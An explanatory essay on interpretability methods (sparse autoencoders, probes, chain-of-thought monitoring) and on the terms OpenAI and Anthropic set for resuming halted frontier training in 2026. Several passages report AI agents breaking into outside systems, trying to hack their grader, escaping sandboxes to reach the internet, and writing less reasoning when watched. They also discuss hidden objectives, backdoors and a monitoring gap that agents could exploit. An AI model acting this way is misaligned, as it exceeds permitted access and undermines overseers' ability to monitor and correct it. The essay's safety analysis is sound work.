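# Interpretability as a condition for resuming frontier AI training

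## What interpretability is and why halted training raises the question

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model, rather than what it outputs. It matters for policy because developers have started to pause the training of their most capable models and must eventually decide whether to resume. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused in September 2026 and resumed on 1 October. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put off its next model until at least January.

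One proposed condition that developers must meet before resuming halted training is that people can see well enough inside the models to know what the models are doing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved some way towards this idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that the criteria for passing a first capability threshold should "focus on monitorability". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends in part on how well they can look inside it. "Well enough" is harder to define, and the difficulty starts with how developers make these models.

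### How a model comes to do what it does

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic steps whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed the network enormous amounts of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. For each weight, an algorithm works out whether a small increase or decrease would have reduced the error, then moves the weight in that direction. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text.

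The other stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces whole answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The rewards used to rest mostly on human judgement. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that developers of models that reason at length now rely heavily on outcome-based rewards, which are given for a correct result however the model reached it.

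Nobody writes down the model's goals or methods at either stage. In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei contrasts this with ordinary software, where a video-game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their review mentions image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, a method that works on anglers' photographs but may not work on a fish in a river.

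### Why good behaviour under test leaves the question open

Two models can give identical answers to every question in a test and still work differently inside. Sometimes they compute the same thing by different methods. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of modular addition, which works like addition on a 12-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. A person would add the numbers in the usual way and subtract 12. Researchers trained a small network on this kind of task and understood only in retrospect that it had learned a method based on the Fourier transform. Roughly, it turns each number into a set of rotations, combines the rotations, and picks the answer that best fits the result. The researchers could not have identified this method from the network's correct answers alone. The difference is harmless because both methods are right on every input.

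Two models can behave alike in testing but differently elsewhere, and the difference can be harmful. Suppose two models write software and both pass ten thousand checks, but one inserts a security hole whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase. Engineers call this kind of flaw a backdoor. Testers will miss it unless they happen to try that phrase, and they cannot try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>50</sup> prompts of just ten tokens.

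A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues and does not reveal when asked or tested. It is a worse problem than a secret phrase that triggers bad behaviour, because the trigger could be the absence of a test. Reinforcement learning gives no sure protection. Reward depends on behaviour, so a model that does a task well because that is its goal gets the same reward as one that does it equally well because high scores serve some other goal. The reward therefore does not push the weights from the second state towards the first. Asking the model about its goals does not help much either. Amodei compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may teach the questioner something but should not be relied on.

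None of this shows how often training produces hidden objectives in practice. In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that the case for deceit and power-seeking rested on "vague theoretical arguments" and lacked solid evidence from real-world scenarios. By September 2026 he was more worried. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. However, this misconduct was visible in the agents' actions, unlike a goal that stays hidden through every test.

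Tests have become weaker evidence of how a model behaves outside them. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), a podcast episode for a general audience, reports that safety testers found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could recognise a test as a test around half the time. Good behaviour in the tests it recognised is little evidence of how it behaves when it thinks a situation is real, although this evaluation awareness does not mean that it behaves worse then. Researchers at Anthropic wrote on the company's alignment blog that, when an alignment process appears to succeed, they would like grounds for confidence that the model is in fact aligned. They thought it unlikely that the field would gain that understanding in time, and even less likely that it would know it had.

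*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) concludes from considerations like these that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because alignment concerns what a model optimises for. This supports making interpretability a condition for resuming training, but it does not show that present methods of looking inside a model can remove the doubt that behaviour alone leaves. Researchers also have to check any explanation of a model's workings on a finite set of inputs.

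### What researchers find inside

While a model processes a prompt, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, at every layer for every token. Unlike the weights, activations change with each input. For the word "Dallas", one layer might hold a list that begins 0.3, −1.2, 0.0 and continues for several thousand entries. A developer can record all of these numbers, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

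A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that represents a concept. Anthropic's researchers found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude. When they strengthened it, Amodei recounts, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the feature changed the model's behaviour.

Early work on image models found features in single neurons, the individual units whose outputs make up the activations. Some neurons responded to cars, for instance, and others to wheels. In language models, most neurons respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the model stores more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can store three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others. If only one feature is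 active, with strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and discarding the negative values leaves the right answer. If all three are active with strength 1, they cancel out and the information is lost. The arrangement therefore works as long as few features are active at a time, but the neurons no longer have separate meanings.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. Its first layer turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list of strengths *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub>, …, nearly all of them zero. Its second layer rebuilds the activations as *x̂* = *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + …, where each *d* is a direction in a dictionary the SAE learns. In a common form, training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λΣ|*f*<sub>i</sub>|, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty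 that keeps the number of active entries small. In the toy case, a successful SAE would learn a dictionary of three directions from pairs of numbers. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, Anthropic found over 30 million features, which Amodei thought was a small fraction of the total.

A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers believe carries out one behaviour. When a user asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". A model that had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin would give the same reply, so researchers need to check the faithfulness of their account of a circuit, which is the degree to which it matches the actual causes of the behaviour.

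A probe is a much simpler tool, a classifier that predicts one property from activations. To build one for falsehood, a researcher might record the activations for a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, then fit a coefficient for each activation value so that the weighted sum is high for the false statements. The researcher can then estimate whether a new statement is false by computing the same sum for it. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. For example, if most of the false statements were about history, the probe may detect whether a statement is about history rather than whether it is false.

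To test whether any of these tools catches real flaws, researchers need a model with a known flaw. They deliberately train the flaw into a model and call the result a model organism, by analogy with the laboratory mouse. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a problem in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

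### Three activities that share a name

Interpretability can refer to quite different kinds of work, so a developer could meet a loosely worded condition for resuming training by doing whichever kind is easiest.

The most ambitious approach is to take a model apart into mechanisms, which Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering. Researchers break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it, revising the parts or the hypothesis when the test fails. SAEs and circuits belong to this programme. Under the review's demanding definition, researchers understand how a network makes decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. This approach is attractive for deciding whether to restart training because nobody has to guess in advance what the flaw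 is.

To read a single property from activations, a researcher starts by picking a concept, such as deception, and then looks for whatever in the network corresponds to it, often with a probe. This is less work than reverse engineering, but it leaves unexamined everything that nobody thought to look for. Both methods require white-box access, which is permission to examine a model's weights and activations. Orgad and colleagues note that the powerful models that motivate much of the research are often proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect them unless the developer grants access.

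Monitoring the chain of thought differs from interpretability because it inspects text that the model has written rather than the model's internals. The chain of thought is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before answering. Anyone with access to it can read it, and an automated monitor can scan it for signs of bad intent. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models often write things like "Let's hack".

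The text is still worth reading because of the transformer architecture, which nearly all frontier models use. In a transformer, information moves upward through a fixed number of layers for each token. A result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only if the model writes it out as a token and then processes that token. Any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues caution that shorter reasoning can take place entirely in the activations, and that even on a hard task the written part may look benign while the incriminating part is left out. Rodriguez adds that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. A criterion of "monitorability", the word in OpenAI's proposal, could cover only legible text, in which case a developer could meet it without anyone examining the model's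 activations.

### The question for a restart

What would interpretability have to achieve to justify resuming training, and which test would show that it had? The most literal standard is a complete list of the model's features, covering everything its activations represent. Another would require causally faithful explanations of the circuits behind dangerous behaviour, meaning that changing the parts an explanation names changes the behaviour as predicted. A third would require inspectors to detect hidden objectives reliably, without having to explain the mechanisms, at a known sensitivity (the share of flawed models they catch) and a known false-positive rate (the share of sound models they wrongly flag). Amodei's "MRI for AI" is a general check-up with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem. Because the model that a restart would produce does not exist yet, inspectors might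 instead examine checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and allow the run to continue only while each copy passes.

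## What a resumption condition must specify and what the halts of 2026 asked for

A standard such as reliable detection of hidden objectives describes what inspectors would have to achieve. To decide whether a particular training run may restart, someone must also specify which model the inspectors examine, what result counts as a pass and who makes the final decision. OpenAI and Anthropic left most of this unspecified when they halted training in 2026, and interpretability played at most a small part in their stated terms for resuming.

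### The parts of a usable condition

Suppose a developer halts a reinforcement-learning run halfway and publishes a condition for resuming it. An outside auditor must conclude that the latest checkpoint has no hidden objective, using a method that, in trials on model organisms, caught at least 18 of 20 planted objectives and wrongly flagged at most 1 of 20 sound models. The auditor's finding is good for 30 days of further training. The method must not flag the checkpoint. If it does, the developer must return to an earlier checkpoint that passes.

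This imaginary condition has eight parts. The claim is that there is no hidden objective, and it applies to the latest checkpoint and the run that would continue from it. The evidence is the auditor's results on the model organisms and the checkpoint, and the test is the method that produced them. The pass mark is 18 of 20 and 1 of 20, with no flag on the checkpoint. The auditor is the judge, the finding lapses after 30 days, and a failure sends the developer back to an earlier checkpoint.

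Leaving out any of these makes it easier to restart training on weak grounds. If the claim is only that the model is "aligned", the developer can choose which meaning of the word to test. If the evidence comes from a smaller model, someone has to argue that it also applies to the large one. A developer that sets the pass mark after seeing the results can set it at whatever the model scored. If nothing follows from a failure, the developer can repeat the test until the model passes. A flawed model with a 10% chance of passing each time would pass at least one of ten independent attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>).

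The expiry date matters because the auditor's finding becomes less accurate as training changes the weights. The LessWrong commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that OpenAI can train GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model, largely within a week and that, if so, pauses in training will not mean very much. At that speed, the 30 days in the example would be far too long.

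In other industries, engineers assemble evidence of this kind into a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for restarting training is harder to write because the system is unfinished and the argument has to cover what the system might become.

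### An earlier scheme for resuming at a safety threshold

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes a scheme for halting and resuming work on frontier models. Whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to discover software vulnerabilities, its developer stops training it and similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and stop comparable work. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold.

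Alaga and Schuett call the threshold for stopping and the threshold for restarting "two sides of the same coin", but they suggest making the restart harder. A model that has failed one set of tests might have to pass a more demanding and more varied set. They propose no figures. They expect the decision to restart to depend on social and organisational factors as well as technical ones, so whoever makes it will need discretion.

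That makes the choice of judge especially important, and Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme that differ mainly in who decides. Each developer could decide for itself, or the developers could decide together under a contract. A shared auditor could give permission, or a regulator could do so on an auditor's advice. They rank purely voluntary pausing last because nobody can enforce it. They find the shared auditor particularly promising because it would apply the same tests to everyone, would probably be less biased than a developer testing its own model, and would not have to wait for legislation. But they doubt that developers would readily give one auditor so much power.

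Interpretability has a small role in the scheme, as one way for investigators to learn why a model failed. Even for that purpose, Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that the research took too long to be practical during a pause. Methods have improved since then, but the time available may still be short, since one of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted 11 days.

### Four roles for interpretability

A condition can give interpretability more or less weight. If a successful inspection is necessary, no run restarts until inspectors have shown that the claim holds, however good the other evidence is. If it is sufficient, a pass allows the restart regardless of the other evidence. The judge can also weigh the inspection alongside behavioural tests and security checks. Or interpretability can serve as a veto, so that a bad finding blocks the run but a clean inspection is not enough to permit it.

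| Role | Inspectors show that the claim holds | The inspection settles nothing | Inspectors find a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Restart possible if all other requirements are met | Run stays halted | Run stays halted |
| Sufficient | Run restarts | Other evidence decides | Other evidence decides |
| One item among several | Counts towards a restart | Counts for little | Counts against a restart |
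| Veto | Other evidence decides | Other evidence decides | Run stays halted |

A necessary condition is easy to confuse with a veto because both can stop a run. A necessary condition requires the developer to show that the model is sound, whereas a veto requires inspectors to show that something is wrong. When the tools are too weak to show either, the run stays halted under a necessary condition but goes ahead under a veto. Two people could therefore agree that "interpretability should be able to stop a restart" and still want opposite outcomes in that case.

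The methods would need to be most reliable if interpretability evidence alone were sufficient to resume training, because no other check would catch what they missed. They could be least reliable if that evidence were one item among several, but this arrangement is also the hardest for an outsider to check. Unless the judge states beforehand how much each item will count, nobody else can tell whether the inspection affected the decision.

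### OpenAI's halts in July and August

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the halts that followed. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then reviewed each workload separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold longer, while the company carried out smaller training runs and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

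As a resumption condition, this identifies the training run and, roughly, the evidence required, but it does not specify a pass mark, a judge or a date. The word "more" adds little, because any additional favourable result would count as more evidence.

OpenAI had a far more exact rule for stopping. When its monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent alert. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule specifies who decides, how long they have, and what happens if they are still unsure. OpenAI published no comparable rule for resuming.

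The monitoring begins with classifiers that read the model's activations to look for misconduct while it is running. This is the closest interpretability came to having a role in these halts. A detection can set off a chain of checks that ends in a halt, but OpenAI did not present the absence of a detection as evidence that a model was safe to train further.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, "after the new safety and security requirements were put in place", according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later. The stated reason had changed. In the August post, the company wanted more evidence about alignment, which is a property of the model, but in its account of the restart it described higher bars for the safety and security of the training environment. A secure environment limits the damage a misaligned model can do, but it is not evidence that the model is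 aligned.

The September post reports alignment results, but OpenAI did not say that the restart depended on them. Its researchers took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in and added honeypots, which are tempting targets that let a model attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for these targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another evaluation, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal to let it take an action.

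These results are encouraging, but they are purely behavioural. A score of zero is also hard to interpret without a sample size, because no attempts in 100 tests would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 3%. Astra's ability to recognise many tests as tests weakens the evidence further. The large run was meant to produce future versions of Astra, and good behaviour in one version does not guarantee good behaviour in the next. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, as the company acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

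OpenAI did not say who approved the restart. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. None of these is an outside judge. The September post included some test results that outsiders could examine, but it did not state a threshold to compare them with.

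### The September pause and the move towards safety cases

OpenAI halted its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

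The evidence for restarting came mainly from an attack exercise. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and some succeeded, finding unknown software flaws, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reported finding no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. Harder routes, and routes the monitors would notice, may still exist. The finding is also about containment, so it would be equally true whether or not the model had a hidden objective. None of the reported reasons for the restart concerned the model's internals.

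Outsiders could check only part of this, and late. OpenAI disclosed the restart three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times reports that the day before this disclosure, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

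While the pause was still in force, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

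The guidelines deal with alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under one guideline, which comes close to a pass mark, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested and should set specific thresholds that block progress. A developer could try to measure this recognition from the model's written reasoning or its activations, so the guideline allows for interpretability but does not require it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not govern the start of a new pretraining run.

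By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to public release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, wording that does not commit it to a review in every case.

In an essay published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed future capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor would have a lower figure. Perplexity would help determine when a developer has reached a threshold, and the decision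 on whether it could go further would focus on monitorability.

OpenAI's November post on managing risk defined monitorability as how well monitors can spot mistakes or unsafe behaviour "from a model's reasoning and actions", which leaves out the model's activations. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman repeated in a post on X that "monitorability and alignment" would limit progress in the immediate term, but added that the details would matter a lot.

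OpenAI says it wants shared standards because it has been making consequential decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable ones. It also says its September pause hurt it competitively. GovAI's scheme was meant to reduce this problem by having other developers pause too, but in 2026 each company set its own terms.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the decision was not prompted by a safety incident or a reasonable concern that one had occurred. This makes it harder to define when the delay should end, because there is no specific failure that Anthropic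 could be expected, at a minimum, to fix before it starts training.

Anthropic wanted time to protect its weights from theft and improve alignment. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, was transferring more than a hundred others, and was revising its reinforcement-learning environments and pretraining data. Smaller research and development projects continued. UNN adds that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, but a count of repairs does not show how many serious flaws remain or how many would be acceptable.

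None of these reported terms requires a finding from interpretability, even though Amodei says control depends partly on the ability to look inside a model. Before pretraining starts, the next model has no trained weights to inspect, so Anthropic could not yet test whether it had a hidden objective. Anthropic could instead examine its existing models, or require its inspection tools to reach a certain standard before the run begins.

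Under a separate measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Mynavi News describes this as time for people to study the new model's properties. But the wait ends after 14 days whatever they find, so it is not a resumption condition. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

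### Who decides when Anthropic is satisfied

The technology blog Tech Trenches objects that "the pause lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, and Anthropic decides what satisfied means". It argues that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. It makes the same complaint about the 14-day rule, which forbids research on capabilities but allows research on safety, because Anthropic draws the line between the two.

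Tech Trenches concedes one external constraint. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something. The disclosure is decent evidence that the delay was real, but it does not help anyone judge whether the company will have good grounds for ending it.

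Others doubt that Anthropic would recognise the need for a longer halt. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Zvi Mowshowitz replies on his blog, thezvi, that Amodei does not explain how he would find out. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also disagrees with the time scale. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement. If he is right, an independent judge applying a strict test in January would most likely have to say no.

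Amodei partly answers the charge of self-judging in his essay, writing that nobody should rely entirely on big technology companies to regulate themselves. He proposes that developers be required to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, and that government agencies or licensed third parties test and audit it. Under the principles Mynavi News lists, authorities could block the training of a model that did not meet safety and security standards suited to its capabilities. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices.

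An outside judge would address the complaint about who decides, but would not settle what counts as enough. Mowshowitz asks who would determine what a risk report must contain and whether it was good enough, and he worries that companies could game the exercise. Tech Trenches also contrasts the essay with a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, according to Politico's reporting in October. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only if the model was about to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The draft specifies the judge and the threshold, but it puts the burden of proof on the government. Evidence that a model had a hidden objective would probably not be enough to stop it unless officials could also show that serious harm was imminent.

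## Listing every feature of a model

Enumerative safety is the hope of listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. The essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* attributes the name to Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and argues that the strategy is doomed.

### Where the idea came from and what it assumes

The idea grew out of Anthropic's research on superposition. In 2022, the company's researchers built toy networks whose features they had chosen, and suggested that a way to list every feature in a real network would help people make claims about all of its behaviour. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explained that safety calls for claims such as "a model will never lie", whereas machine learning normally works with averages over typical inputs. A model can receive an unlimited variety of prompts, but it may represent them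 all using the same set of features. Olah wrote that a complete set of features "might give one a hook to enumerate over", but called the idea vague and highly speculative.

The argument needs five premises:

1. The model's computation decomposes into features.
2. The dictionary contains all of them.
3. The label on each feature is right.
4. A person reading the labels can recognise a dangerous feature.
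5. A model without the dangerous feature cannot produce the dangerous behaviour.

If all five premises are true, a search that finds no dangerous feature shows that the model will not behave in the dangerous way. But someone who is 90% sure of each premise, and thinks they are independent, can be only about 59% sure that all five are true.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

The dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with a variant of the usual objective, averaged over many tokens:

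‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) ‖*d*<sub>i</sub>‖

As before, *x* is the activations, *x̂* the reconstruction and *f*<sub>i</sub> the strength of dictionary direction *d*<sub>i</sub>. The SAE computes each strength as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. The number λ, which Templeton and colleagues set at 5, is the weight given to the penalty on activity. The added factor ‖*d*<sub>i</sub>‖ is the length of the direction. Without it, the SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

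This formula does not measure whether the directions the SAE finds are meaningful or whether the model uses them. Templeton and colleagues call it a proxy for what they want and say they do not know how to tell whether they have balanced its two parts well.

The penalty can also distort the dictionary. Suppose a model represents the word "snake" by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "begins with S" and one for "snake". An SAE with an entry for each direction has a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single entry pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the word just as well at a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the single entry, and the "begins with S" entry does not activate on "snake". Researchers call this feature absorption. An inspector relying on a "deception" entry would likewise miss any kinds of deception that a narrower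 entry had absorbed.

### Whether the computation breaks up into features

There is good evidence that some features affect a model's output. Templeton and colleagues found one that responds to code functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function. They then artificially activated this feature while Claude read a function that multiplies. When they asked for the function's result on 1 and 2, Claude answered 3 instead of 2 and said that the function returned a sum.

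The whole computation may not break up this way. Templeton and colleagues say the theory behind SAEs has had little testing, and they find it quite plausible that some features are higher-dimensional shapes instead of single directions. The small network that learned modular addition by rotation gives a possible example, since a position on a circle takes two coordinates and neither is very informative without the other. Templeton and colleagues also describe a problem they consider very fundamental, which is that a model may spread one feature over several layers, so an SAE trained on one layer captures only part of it.

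### How much the dictionaries miss

Anthropic's May 2024 dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet is still a useful case because the researchers were open about its gaps. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on activations from the middle of the model. In the largest, 65% of the entries were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million live entries.

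To look for gaps, the researchers gave the model the name of a concept, took the five most active features and checked whether any specifically represented it. Claude could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They had no estimate of the total and no way of knowing when they had found every feature. With their methods, finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had. They concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

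The dictionaries tended to miss rarer concepts. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. An SAE with *N* live features was more likely than not to contain a concept if it appeared at least about once in every *N* tokens of training text. Finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore probably take about a billion live features, more than 80 times as many as Anthropic had. This matters for safety because a backdoor phrase, or a plan that applies only in unusual circumstances, could be very rare in the data.

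The reconstruction error is also a poor guide to what is missing. Anthropic's SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. But even an SAE that explained 99.9% could miss a dangerous feature if that feature was rarely active. Suppose 300 features are active on each token and contribute equally to the variance. A feature that is active on one token in a million then accounts for about one part in 300 million of the total.

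An experiment with artificial data shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance in activations while missing most of the features that produced them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. They then trained four modern kinds of SAE and compared each true feature with its nearest dictionary entry. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found almost exclusively the most common features.

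TopK, which allows only a fixed number of entries to be active at once, did much better when every feature was equally common. It recovered 99.9% of them, while a similar design called BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. That difference gives defenders of SAEs some reason to hope that better designs will help. The results also may not carry over to language models, because the artificial features were random directions, without the clusters of related concepts that a language model has. But the researchers could tell success from failure only because they knew the right answer. BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance in that test, which would usually be considered reasonably strong.

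### Whether the entries are the model's own

Even a dictionary that reconstructed the activations perfectly might divide them differently from the way the model does. The 1-million-entry SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco. The 4-million-entry SAE had two, and the largest had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it makes "all the features" hard to define, because a larger dictionary may always split the features further.

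Olah's essay suggests a partial answer. Features often form families, such as one for each combination of a word and a language, and people can understand a very large database if it has a clear structure. On this view, having eleven features for San Francisco is no more of a problem than having a more detailed map of the city. That works if the finer features divide up the coarse one cleanly. With absorption, however, the coarse feature fails to activate in some cases it should cover. Templeton and colleagues also warned that some of their results might change if an SAE grouped concepts about AI or dishonesty differently.

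Dictionaries also depend on chance. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies that found SAEs highly sensitive to their settings and to the random numbers training starts from. If two equally good SAEs give different lists for the same model, at least one of the lists is incomplete or divides the model up in a partly arbitrary way. A developer could also train several SAEs and submit the one with the most reassuring list.

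Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual measures of quality would notice if an SAE had learned very little. They trained SAEs on two open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, and held some of the parts at or near random values. Among the versions they tried, one kept the dictionary directions at their random starting values and another let them move only a limited distance. These handicapped SAEs came close to normal ones on every measure:

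| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Normal SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Success of automated labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison with the version whose directions could move is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because that version could still learn a good deal in training. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. After such a turn, a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature it was originally orthogonal to. The result casts more doubt on the measures than on SAEs. If a developer submitted these scores to show that its list of features was faithful, they would be weak evidence.

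In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from the standard set of SAE tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. At some settings, both gave an SAE lower scores the longer it trained. The most reliable measure is how accurately a few features can identify a known concept, averaged over 113 datasets. On a widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the average accuracy was 76% with one feature and 80% with five. Many concepts evidently do not have a feature of their own that an inspector could look up.

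In 2025, Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than simple probes on practical tasks. In such comparisons, researchers train one classifier on the model's raw activations and another on the SAE's feature strengths, then test both on new examples. If the SAE had isolated the concepts the model uses, its features should be at least as useful as the raw activations. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite such results as part of a wider shift towards more pragmatic methods, which DeepMind joined. They add that automatically labelled features have also done poorly at detecting deception.

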